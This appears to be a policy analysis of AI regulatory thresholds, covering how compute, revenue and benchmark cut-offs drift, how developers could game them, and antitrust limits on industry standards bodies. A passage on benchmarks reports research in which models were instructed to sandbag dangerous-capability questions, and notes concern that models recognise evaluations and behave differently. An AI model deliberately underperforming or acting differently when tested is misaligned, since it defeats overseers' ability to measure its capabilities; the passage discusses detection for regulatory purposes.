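| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit stayed the same for almost four years, and then the Clinton administration raised it four times in 18 months. Congress had made this harder in 1997 by requiring a 180-day wait before some increases could take effect, but it cut the wait to 60 days in 2000. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of performance.

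Over the whole period the limit rose by about 70% a year, far less than sixfold, and the government still struggled to keep up. It raised the limit because 10,000-MTOPS computers were on sale everywhere and the controls no longer kept them from anyone, not because they had become less useful to a weapons designer. An AI regulator may face the same choice when many developers can build a model that was once rare.

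In bank regulation, for example, Congress updated a threshold too slowly and then, arguably, raised it too far. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter federal standards on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Regional banks complained for years that this threshold covered firms whose failure would not threaten the financial system. Congress raised it to $250 billion in May 2018, but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks with more than $100 billion.

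Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve had discretion over the standards for banks of that size and had chosen lighter ones. The transition periods were also long, so the bank, which passed $100 billion in 2021, would not have faced its first supervisory stress test until 2024. People still argue about whether tougher rules would have saved it, but three years is clearly too long a transition for a company that doubles in size in one year.

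### Who can change the number, and how quickly

The current AI laws and proposals differ a great deal in how they would be updated.

| Instrument | Who decides | Direction | Schedule | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A Commerce Department official, by regulation | Up only | Review at least every two years | At least 180 days after the final rule |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, by delegated act | Up or down | When necessary | Three months or more for Parliament and Council to object |
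| California SB 53 | The legislature, after a state department's recommendation | Up or down | Recommendations every year from 2027 | Depends on the amending law |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body itself | Up or down | "Regularly" for coverage; perhaps quarterly for safety tests | Not specified |

#### The one-way clause in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives bill lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The Under Secretary must set them at the level that best covers the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency".

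These instructions don't match the Under Secretary's power to change the threshold. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise a compute threshold, because more developers can afford to cross it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but the Under Secretary can't do that. If the first review found that most dangerous models used 5 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary would have to leave the threshold unchanged and wait for Congress to act.

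The clause makes the law more predictable, because a developer below the threshold knows that no official can bring it under the law by changing a number. The clause also answers an objection that the blogger Zvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, came across soon after the bill's introduction, that a regulator could threaten open-source AI by moving the thresholds. Under the July text, moving them could only release developers from duties.

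But that makes the 180 days' notice hard to understand. Developers need time to prepare when a rule is about to cover them. Raising a threshold frees some developers from the rule, so the delay mostly keeps them under duties that the Under Secretary has already decided they shouldn't have. The notice period would make more sense in a bill that allowed the thresholds to go down.

#### Brussels and Sacramento

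The Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold by delegated act in light of developments such as algorithmic improvements. A delegated act amends certain details of an EU law without a full legislative procedure. Parliament or the Council of member states can block it within three months, and either can extend that period by three more. Kumar and Manning note that the threshold can be raised or lowered. The Commission has less need to change it than an American agency would, because it can designate an individual capable model that falls below the threshold.

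California's process is slower because changing the definitions requires a new bill and the governor's signature. The Department of Technology will advise the legislature every year on whether to change them, and this advice could still matter a lot. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies the policy should cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. But at the sixfold annual rate, a two-year delay between a recommendation and a new law would make the recommended number 36 times too high.

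If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 while New York and Illinois stayed at 10^26, developers would no longer have one threshold for all three states. This would be a minor inconvenience for a company that has to calculate its training compute anyway.

#### Speed and notice

A standards body that changed its test every quarter would have the smallest drift. At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by only about a third over three months. But the incumbent in the worked example needs 84 days for pretraining and more time for reinforcement learning, so the body could change the test after the company had committed its chips and before it had a finished model.

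How much an unexpected duty harms a company depends on what the duty requires. A 30-day review delays a release by about a month. Having to write a risk framework and hire an auditor is much worse, because a company can't do either well in a few weeks.

The sensible solution is for the body to update the threshold quickly but give newly covered developers time before the slower duties begin. The FRONTIER Act already does this by giving newly large developers 90 days. Simple duties such as incident reporting could start at once. The Silicon Valley Bank case is a reason to limit the grace period to months.

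### When a benchmark stops working

Benchmark thresholds avoid the efficiency problem, since a score doesn't depend on how much compute produced it. But they also become outdated when benchmarks saturate, meaning that the leading models all score near the maximum. Ho and colleagues found that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. *My picture of the present in AI* describes this happening to an older benchmark that the evaluator METR uses to measure how long a task a model can complete. That benchmark has no maximum score in principle, but it had mostly run out of tasks that were long enough.

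A regulator can't keep raising a benchmark score threshold the way it can a compute threshold, because scores stop at 100%. Once models score close to that, the regulator has to replace the test, which can unintentionally change which models are covered. A model that was well below the cut-off on the old test may be above it on the new one.

Ho and colleagues offer a partial solution, a statistical method that puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale, so that two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. A standards body could set its cut-off on that scale and replace individual benchmarks as they stopped being useful. This would make changes much less abrupt, though the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its index, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. If the cut-off were 155, the model's best estimate would be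 just below it, but its true score could be well above.

The threshold also needs to specify the testing conditions. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows that an AI agent's measured capability changes with the amount of compute it is allowed to use during the test. A model might score 75 with a small compute budget and 85 with a large one. If the rule specifies only a score of 80 or more, whoever sets the budget decides whether the model is covered, and could change that decision every quarter without changing the published threshold.

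A test can be worth keeping even after it becomes too easy for leading models. Suppose a benchmark reliably shows whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and after two years every leading model passes. The test no longer identifies the frontier, but it still correctly identifies models with a dangerous skill, even as their number grows. Hassabis's plan to replace benchmarks that become too easy suits a rule about the most advanced models, but a rule about dangerous models should keep the old test and its cut-off.

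## How developers can avoid or game a threshold

A threshold can become outdated without anyone trying to avoid it. A developer can also deliberately change whether it is covered by altering the quantity the rule measures, without making its model less dangerous. The method depends on whether the rule measures compute, money or benchmark scores.

### Four gaps in compute thresholds

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that could let a developer build a more capable model while staying below a compute threshold. The American rule it examines, President Biden's executive order, addressed none of them. Later laws have closed the loophole for fine-tuning and partly closed the one for model expansion.

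| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | EU AI Act | SB 53, amended RAISE Act and FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model that is below the threshold | None, but the extra operations might not count | Counted | Counted |
| Reusing a model, including distillation | Up to about tenfold | Training of the stronger model not counted | No explicit rule |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% | Both stages counted | Both stages probably counted |
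| Heavier computation at the time of use | About a hundredfold, if each request uses 100 to 1,000 times as much | Not counted | Not counted |

Under Biden's order, a developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with another 3 × 10^25, and argued that it had never crossed 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. They had calculated from published experiments that about 14.4% was the smallest increase that reliably improved a model. The newer American texts count all later training, which is safer because a 15% exemption would give developers a second threshold to stay under. Large developers already log their chip use, so they should be able to count all of it.

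The American texts count only what "the developer" does to an earlier model, so companies might avoid a threshold by having one pretrain a model and another finish it. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose treating companies in a formal partnership as one developer. They also suggest that developers count their own open releases from, say, the previous six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-trained model, download it again and restart the count from zero.

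#### Distillation

The tenfold saving is a rough figure. Pistillo and Villalobos base it partly on distilled models that are about ten times smaller than the models they learned from, but the smaller models may not perform as well. In the experiment they chart, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

A developer could also train a powerful model, keep it secret and sell only a distilled version that falls below the threshold. SB 53 would still apply to that company, because training the secret model would make it a frontier developer. But the company would not have to publish a report on the distilled model, which is the one its customers use.

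New York's original RAISE Act had a clause covering some distilled models. The amendments Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 removed it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The old clause covered a distilled model only if computing for that model cost more than $5 million. Fenwick & West's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, written while SB 1047 was pending, cites an estimate that 10^25 operations cost $7 million to $10 million. At that price, the open-weight lab in the worked example would have spent $2 million to $3 million on its 3 × 10^24 operations, too little for the clause to apply.

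Casper and colleagues warn that accounting standards may achieve little if they ignore a stronger model used to improve the one being assessed. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of training R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used to improve it. The Frontier Model Forum's accounting guidance also leaves out the stronger model. Casper and colleagues credited the European Commission's draft guidelines with counting it, but the final version excludes it.

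A drafter could close the worst part of the gap by counting the stronger model's training toward the threshold whenever the same developer, an affiliate or a formal partner trained it, since the developer can get the records in those cases. A small company that distils a commercial model to summarise emails would stay outside the law, but so would an open-weight lab that distils a competitor's model. Covering that lab would require a capability test or a power to designate individual models, like the European Commission's.

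#### Expansion and computation at the time of use

In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. If the combined compute from both stages exceeds the threshold, the EU's cumulative count covers the expanded model, and the American definitions probably do too. Pistillo and Villalobos propose lowering the American threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations for expanded models, to account for the compute the technique saves. This treats an ordinary efficiency gain as a loophole, and doing the same for every good training method would require many separate thresholds.

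Computation at the time of use is a bigger problem, since none of these laws counts it. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert any computation above the usual amount into its training equivalent and add that to the training total. This would be hard to administer, because customers often decide how long a model runs on a problem after the developer has settled the model's legal status. Using extra computation at this stage is also an expensive way to avoid a law, since someone pays for it on every request. A capability test with a stated computing budget would address the problem more directly.

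Developers can also combine models. Fenwick & West describes researchers who joined six open models, each trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, into a system that beat GPT-4o on one benchmark. A definition that applies to systems as well as models, as in Senator Warner's Secure AI Act, could cover such combinations.

#### A false count

The simplest way to avoid a compute threshold is to underreport the compute used. A cloud company's usage records can help expose this. As *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out, a customer's total compute use is an upper limit on any single training run on that company's machines.

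Cloud records can more easily confirm that a developer stayed below a compute threshold than prove that it lied about doing so. If a developer rents all its computing power from one cloud company and used 5 × 10^25 operations in total, none of its training runs can have reached a threshold of 10^26. If the total is 3 × 10^26, the developer may have trained one model above the threshold or ten smaller ones below it.

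Casper and colleagues would also require an itemised compute report that auditors can check, with a reason for each estimate and exclusion. This would help only if developers just below the threshold had to file it. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require developers to include training compute in what they publish about each frontier model, and a developer that estimates its compute at 9 × 10^25 operations doesn't have to publish such a report. Requiring a confidential compute report from every developer above half the threshold would let the regulator check these estimates.

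### Revenue and spending

A company could try to stay below a revenue threshold by training models in one subsidiary and selling them through another. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act address this by counting the revenue of affiliates, which are companies under common control. The FRONTIER Act also counts affiliates' AI spending, but the drafting error in its definition of an affiliate leaves a loophole for the simplest structure, in which a parent controls the developer directly.

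Even a well-drafted affiliate rule depends on control, so if an independent partner sells the model and keeps most of the revenue, that revenue may not count toward the developer's total. Drafters could also count revenue that partners earn from the developer's models. Ownership records would help expose artificial splits. The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires privately held large developers to name anyone who owns at least 5%, or did in the past five years, but a company that stays out of the "large" tier by splitting itself doesn't have to register.

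Delaying a sale helps a developer more under an annual test than under one repeated every month. Suppose a frontier developer has earned $495 million by mid-December and is about to deliver a $20 million order. If it delivers in January instead, it stays below California's $500 million threshold and avoids the heavier duties for another year. The same delay would gain it only about one month under the FRONTIER Act, which repeats its 36-month test every month. An auditor could spot the tactic by looking for sales that regularly slip from December into January.

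The FRONTIER Act's spending test ignores how a company books its costs. That leaves fewer accounting choices to exploit, but two problems remain:

- **Free computing.** The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred". If a partner supplies chips in return for access to the model, the developer might argue that it paid nothing. SB 1047 valued computing at market cloud prices, and a spending test could do the same.
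- **Safety work.** The bill's total includes security and evaluation. A developer slightly above $1 billion could therefore leave the "large" tier by cutting its safety budget. Casper and colleagues would exclude work that only reduces risk, if the developer can justify the exclusion to an auditor. Without that check, companies would start to call ordinary research "safety".

Requiring a developer to pass both the revenue and the spending test is a more serious weakness, because a company with rich investors could give its product away to keep its revenue below $50 million. Casper and colleagues recommend that crossing either a compute or a cost threshold should be enough, and their argument applies equally well to revenue and spending. Spending is harder to game than revenue, because a company can postpone revenue for years but can't easily spend less on AI without doing less AI development.

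### Benchmarks

Developers may want a higher benchmark score, if "Frontier-class" status attracts customers, or a lower one, if it delays every release by a month.

A developer can change its benchmark result by choosing which version of a model to submit. In April 2025, Meta advertised a second-place ranking for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where users compare two models' answers. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. When LMArena tested the version released to the public, it ranked 32nd. A benchmark threshold would have the same weakness unless it required developers to submit the version they release.

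New questions can expose a model that has learned the old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) compared models' results on a popular mathematics benchmark with their results on about 1,000 new problems written to match it. Some model families did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models did about equally well on both sets. A standards body could repeat this check by keeping its questions secret and replacing some of them each time.

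Deliberately low scores are harder to detect. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to fail questions about dangerous subjects, and both models largely kept their scores on general ones. A model with excellent general scores and poor hacking scores should therefore be examined more closely, though its developer may have removed the dangerous knowledge, which produces the same pattern. An evaluator can often tell the difference by briefly fine-tuning the model on the subject, because a model usually recovers a hidden skill much faster than it could learn that skill from scratch.

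A model could score low on a coverage test without anyone at the company intending it, if the model recognised the test and behaved differently. IT之家 reports a similar concern from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who warned that models' growing awareness of evaluations makes it harder to interpret the improvement in Claude's alignment scores.

Outside evaluators can make a threshold harder to avoid or game if they are independent and have enough access, including to a version of the model without safeguards. The FRONTIER Act bars compliance auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or being paid based on the result. But the developer still picks the auditor, so it can look for a lenient one. The regulator or standards body should assign the evaluator for tests that determine whether a model is covered.

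#### When the body games its own test

Members of an industry body that sets a threshold could influence its benchmarks and cut-off, so they may not need to manipulate any scores. In the worked example, the cut-off was 80, the incumbent's first release scored 82 and the open-weight lab's model scored 84. If the incumbent persuaded the body to raise the cut-off to 83, its first release would be exempt, but the open-weight lab's model would still be covered. The incumbent could defend 83 as easily as 80 on technical grounds.

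A body that sets a threshold could keep its members' models below it by setting the bar just above them, giving more weight to a subject in which a member's model is weak, or changing the computing budget for the test. The effect on rivals also raises competition questions, but a body could do this even if there were no rivals to harm.

Outsiders could detect this if the body published every tested model's score on every benchmark it had considered, including those it rejected. They could then work out which companies each alternative would have covered. The body should also settle its method before anyone runs the tests on current models, and members should have no vote on the cut-off. The FRONTIER Act would license verification organisations only if they showed they were independent of the AI industry. A body that its members fund and control could not meet that standard.

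### What companies did at other thresholds

American securities law provides good evidence that companies change their behaviour to stay below a threshold. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to assess their internal financial controls and, in many cases, pay an outside auditor to review the assessment. Companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million got repeated delays and, in 2010, a permanent exemption from the auditor's review.

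The exemption was valuable. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies near the threshold and found that compliance nearly doubled their audit fees. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that exempt companies invested less than comparison firms and paid out more cash to shareholders. The exempt companies also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings. All of these can hold down a company's public float without improving its financial controls.

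*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) compared the number of companies just below several public-float thresholds with the number expected if companies were spread smoothly across sizes. It found significantly more companies than expected just below the thresholds, and used the size of this excess to estimate that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value.

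The Sarbanes-Oxley threshold was easier to avoid than the FRONTIER Act's would be, because whether a company was covered depended largely on its float on a single day, at the end of its second quarter. But under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2005, a company whose float had crossed $75 million stayed covered until it fell below $50 million, a figure the commission later raised to $60 million. An AI law could also set a lower threshold for leaving coverage than for entering it, using revenue, spending or benchmark scores.

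The second case is the US restriction on exporting AI chips to China, introduced in October 2022. It covered chips that reached two limits, one on processing performance and one on the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia's A100 had a processing performance of 4,992, above the limit of 4,800, and a connection speed exactly at the limit of 600 gigabytes per second. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but connections of 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified the faster H100 in a similar way to make the H800.

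Nvidia openly and legally slowed the connections between its A800 chips to stay below the US export-control threshold, and said that the A800 met the government's "clear test". The slower connections made the chip less useful for large training runs, but not enough to achieve what the government wanted. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had modified in the same way.

In October 2023 the government dropped the connection-speed limit and added a test of performance relative to chip size. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose performance score of 2,368 was just below one of the new limits, 2,400. Its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it well suited to running models. The government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. Each time, Nvidia lowered the specifications that the rule measured and kept or improved other features that customers valued.

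The A800 was possible because the 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached both limits. The "large" tier in the FRONTIER Act has the same structure, so a developer would only have to stay below whichever threshold was easier to avoid.

### Avoidance and efficiency

No one has publicly shown that an AI developer deliberately kept a model below a legal threshold. Anthropic is the obvious company to examine because it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, but the evidence suggests it did so for efficiency. It already has larger models, so it gains little under SB 53 by keeping others small, and it supports a threshold of 10^25, which would cover more of them. It also volunteered this information. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged a competitive disadvantage in publishing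 it. This is the company's own account, but a developer trying to avoid the threshold would be unlikely to publicize that its models fall below it.

Developers have also made models more efficient when they had no threshold to avoid. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) notes that Llama 3 8B outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B. By the standard formula, training took about 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and about 4 × 10^24 for Falcon, both below the 10^25 threshold. Cohere also warned that compute thresholds could encourage gaming. As a developer, it had an interest in the debate, but the incentive it described is real.

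The lack of proven cases of developers gaming a threshold is weak reassurance, because developers keep their training compute secret, SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and complying with it costs little compared with building a frontier model. Developers would have a much stronger incentive to avoid a threshold if they had to pass a review before they could sell a model.

To distinguish avoidance from ordinary efficiency, investigators can ask whether the company's choice would make sense without the rule. A better algorithm saves money whether or not there is a threshold. Avoidance usually requires a sacrifice, as when companies near the Sarbanes-Oxley threshold gave up investment or Nvidia slowed its chips' connections. A developer that stopped a successful training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, or paid extra to divide it between two companies, would need to explain why. Counting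 cases just below a threshold can help reveal avoidance among thousands of public companies, but it would prove little with only a few frontier developers. Investigators would need planning documents and testimony from staff.

Other laws have anti-avoidance clauses that drafters of an AI law could adapt. Under US merger rules, companies must notify the government of deals above a certain size, and the agencies disregard any arrangement companies use to avoid notification. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids large platforms from splitting up their services to get below its thresholds. An AI law could disregard any division of companies, training runs or contracts whose main purpose was to avoid coverage.

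An anti-avoidance clause should apply only where a developer meant to avoid the threshold, or it would penalise developers for finding better algorithms. But intent is hard to prove, especially if a company's lawyers have told its engineers what not to write down. The European Commission avoids this difficulty because it can designate a capable model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations without showing why the developer stopped there.

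## Who is excluded, and when exclusion breaks competition law

A threshold can put developers at a disadvantage even if they never try to avoid it. American antitrust law limits how far a private body may disadvantage developers in this way, particularly when its members compete with those it shuts out.

### Three forms of exclusion

A developer may fall outside the rules, have no say in the body that writes them, or be unable to afford compliance.

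| Form of exclusion | Developers it mainly affects | Designs that tend to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the rules | Start-ups and open-weight developers that want official recognition | High compute or revenue thresholds; rules limited to closed models; coverage by signature |
| Outside the body that writes the rules | Start-ups, academic groups, open-weight developers, foreign labs | Private eligibility criteria set by founding members |
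| Priced out by compliance | Small developers of capable models | Benchmark thresholds with no test of company size |

Developers usually benefit from falling outside the rules, because they have no reports to file and no review to wait for. Exclusion becomes a disadvantage if coverage brings something valuable, such as a label that customers look for.

Compliance costs are a bigger problem under a benchmark threshold than under a compute threshold. Suppose evaluations, an audit and a few extra staff cost a hypothetical $5 million a year. The start-up in the worked example earns only about $13 million a year, but it could pay because it spends $1.5 billion on AI. The open-weight lab spent perhaps $2 million to $3 million on computing for its model, so another $5 million might end the project. That lab is covered by the benchmark rule but not by any of the compute thresholds for frontier models.

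University groups rarely train models near any of these thresholds, but they struggle to get access to other developers' models and a say in the rules. De Mooy reported in August that roughly 100 organisations had early access to restricted models under the federal government's informal process, which had no published eligibility criteria. De Mooy expected that researchers and smaller firms would never have the standing to negotiate.

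Open-weight developers cannot fulfil some duties. A closed developer can patch or withdraw a faulty model, but TechCentral notes that no authority can recall a model once its weights are public.

Foreign labs also have political problems. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a non-American developer may raise national security concerns in its own country by submitting a model to the NSA for classified evaluation. Hassabis would apply the American body's rules to models from every country, but TechCentral observes that African governments would have no say in that body.

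### How private criteria could favour incumbents

Large developers can benefit from strict rules even though they have to follow them, because many compliance costs are fixed and take up a smaller share of a large company's budget. For the incumbent in the worked example, the same $5 million is less than a tenth of a percent of its AI revenue.

The aicentral blog post *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold influences whether and when a competitor's model clears it. This influence can favor incumbents even without bad faith, because their engineers naturally choose tests of the abilities they have worked on, and their own models tend to do well on those tests.

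The label may matter most, because a hospital choosing between two models might prefer the one from a certified "Frontier Lab", even though the title would mean only that the developer's model was powerful enough to need testing. An insurer could also charge more to cover a business that used an untested model. Ropes & Gray expect voluntary schemes with broad participation to become standards of care, the level of caution that courts and customers expect of a responsible company. If that happened, a small developer would need the label to compete.

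Commercial motives don't prove that the safety concerns are insincere. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, thinks many of the companies' views are sincere but sees a conflict of interest, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The article also cites Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Companies with such a short lead have an obvious reason to want cheaper rivals slowed down. But a 30-day review that applied only to the leaders would use up about a quarter of that lead, so whether a rule helps the incumbents depends heavily on where its threshold falls.

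#### How good the replies are

Private criteria would exempt models below the frontier, which would spare most start-ups and universities the cost. The exemption would not help the open-weight lab, because its cheap model would still meet the criteria. Exempt developers would also lack the label. A standards body could solve that problem by testing any model whose developer asks and publishing the results, so that customers would see a safety result instead of a label.

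If any developer with a good enough model qualifies, the founders can't turn away a rival they dislike. But this doesn't address the objection from Cohere's Aidan Gomez, which was about who writes the rules.

The best reply is to give outsiders control. According to TechCentral, independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board that Hassabis proposed. They could outvote the companies on a cut-off, at least if the companies did not appoint them. But boards usually leave the details to committees, and a committee staffed by the founders could still choose the benchmarks, so its members need to be independent too.

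### Small developers under statutory thresholds

Legislatures also exclude developers, but their high compute and revenue thresholds mostly exempt small developers from duties. The same thresholds let a small firm with a dangerous model avoid those duties, as the open-weight lab does under California's law and the FRONTIER Act.

Covering developers instead of models doesn't remove this problem. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy nonprofit, recommended that the federal government choose which developers to review, because a system's capabilities come from a combination of models, software and computing power. This is sensible for companies that officials know about, but a new company could release a powerful model before anyone thought to add that company to the list.

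To cover small firms without ruining them, a government can pay for their tests. It can also start with duties that cost little, such as incident reporting, and reserve yearly audits for companies with more money. Either approach would let a legislature justify a lower threshold than it could if every covered developer had to pay the full cost.

### The unpublished federal framework

The review framework under Executive Order 14409 gave a few large companies another kind of advantage, because they knew more about the rules than their competitors did. In July the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House Moves Toward Voluntary AI Model Review Framework* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) also reported that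 the three companies gave feedback, though a White House official said the administration was engaging with "many more" companies. Officials will share the classified threshold with developers only "as appropriate".

On 4 August the administration briefed companies in Washington. Accounts of who attended differ:

- Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with "a variety of smaller companies".
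- Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, also named Google, and relayed a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room for the discussion of the framework.
- Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported in September that the administration's conversations had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies.

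All three could be right if officials invited a few small companies and left out most others. The evidence that large companies got an earlier and closer look is much stronger than the evidence that officials shut out every small company.

Nolan reported that the framework applied to closed models that had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed national security risks, but that it did not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Open-weight developers therefore seem to escape review, which could help them catch up, but some of them worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* describes a worry that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they know too little about the process.

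#### The campaign to publish it

On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked President Trump to release the framework. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, they accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but argued that it must disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could distort the market, let those companies capture their regulator and entrench their models. They also wanted Congress to have the text while it drafted its own rules.

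The letter does not name a developer that had lost customers, so its claim about the market is a prediction. The prediction is reasonable because, among competing companies, only those that have read the rules can plan a release around a possible 30-day review.

Members of Congress raised similar concerns. In August, five Democratic senators argued that an unpredictable process for restricting models could drive customers to Chinese open-weight models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. In October, two Democratic senators asked about industry influence on the White House's AI framework, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

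The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release models and which customers get access, without oversight from Congress or the public. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Its index lists the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July, according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

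Another 28 of the records are messages telling AI labs which "trusted partners" may use a covered model before release. The government withheld them, saying the names came from confidential customer lists. If so, buying from a large lab was apparently a way to get early access. A bank that used only open models would have had no supplier to put its name forward.

### What the antitrust cases decided

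Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing among competitors, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which works in steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, often by showing that the defendants have market power.
2. The defendants show that the agreement also has a benefit for competition, such as a better product.
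3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

A private plaintiff that wins an antitrust case normally collects three times its losses. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to technical standards, because standards can make products safer and easier to compare. Three Supreme Court decisions show when a standard-setting or membership body violates antitrust law.

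#### Hydrolevel (1982)

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a safety code for boilers, which most states had adopted. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. The device included a time delay, unlike the one made by the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller.

A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. The vice-president and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a question to the society, and the chairman then wrote the society's reply, which suggested that a device with a time delay would be unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

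Hydrolevel had already gone out of business by the time the Supreme Court ruled. The Court held the society liable because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society had gained nothing. The majority called such organisations "rife with opportunities for anticompetitive activity".

#### Northwest Wholesale Stationers (1985)

About 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest jointly owned a wholesaler. They expelled one shop, Pacific Stationery, without notice or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the wholesaler, but it lost the share of profits that in effect gave members lower prices.

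Pacific argued that this was a group boycott and therefore illegal in itself. The Supreme Court held that expulsion from such a cooperative can be illegal in itself only if the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something competitors need. The lack of a hearing did not decide the question either way. The court sent the case back for analysis under the rule of reason.

#### Allied Tube (1988)

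The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many governments adopt and that insurers, inspectors and builders rely on. In 1980 the association was about to vote on a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in more buildings. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 new members to vote against it and paid their expenses. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

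The steel makers had broken none of the association's rules. They argued that their campaign was an attempt to influence legislation, because governments would adopt the resulting code. Antitrust law generally lets companies lobby government together, even to hurt a competitor. But the Supreme Court refused to extend that immunity to companies that had voted on a private standard in which they had a financial interest. The plaintiff, a maker of plastic conduit, recovered damages for sales it lost because the code itself influenced the market, but not for any it lost because governments adopted the code as law.

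#### What Congress changed in 2004

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to judge a standards body under the rule of reason if the body has open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. Such a body can also limit private damages to the plaintiff's actual losses by notifying the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of its work.

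The Act does not extend this protection to the companies taking part. A competitor that misused a standards committee could still owe triple damages.

### A body whose founders set the criteria

If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic launched their planned authority without government oversight and chose its first benchmarks, a court would treat their joint decisions as agreements under Section 1 because the companies compete with one another. The legal risk would depend mainly on what they agreed to and how they used it.

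| Conduct | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Publishing benchmarks after open consultation and letting any developer take the test | Rule of reason; probably lawful |
| Letting a founder's employee rule that a rival's model fails, for the founder to use in sales | As in *Hydrolevel*, a serious risk for the founder and the authority |
| Refusing membership without a hearing | Rule of reason, unless rivals need membership to compete and the authority has no good reason for the refusal |
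| Packing the vote on a cut-off with friendly members | No lobbying immunity after *Allied Tube*; rule of reason |
| Jointly asking Congress to adopt a cut-off | Generally protected as lobbying |
| Agreeing not to train models beyond a limit | The highest risk, because a court could see it as a limit on output |

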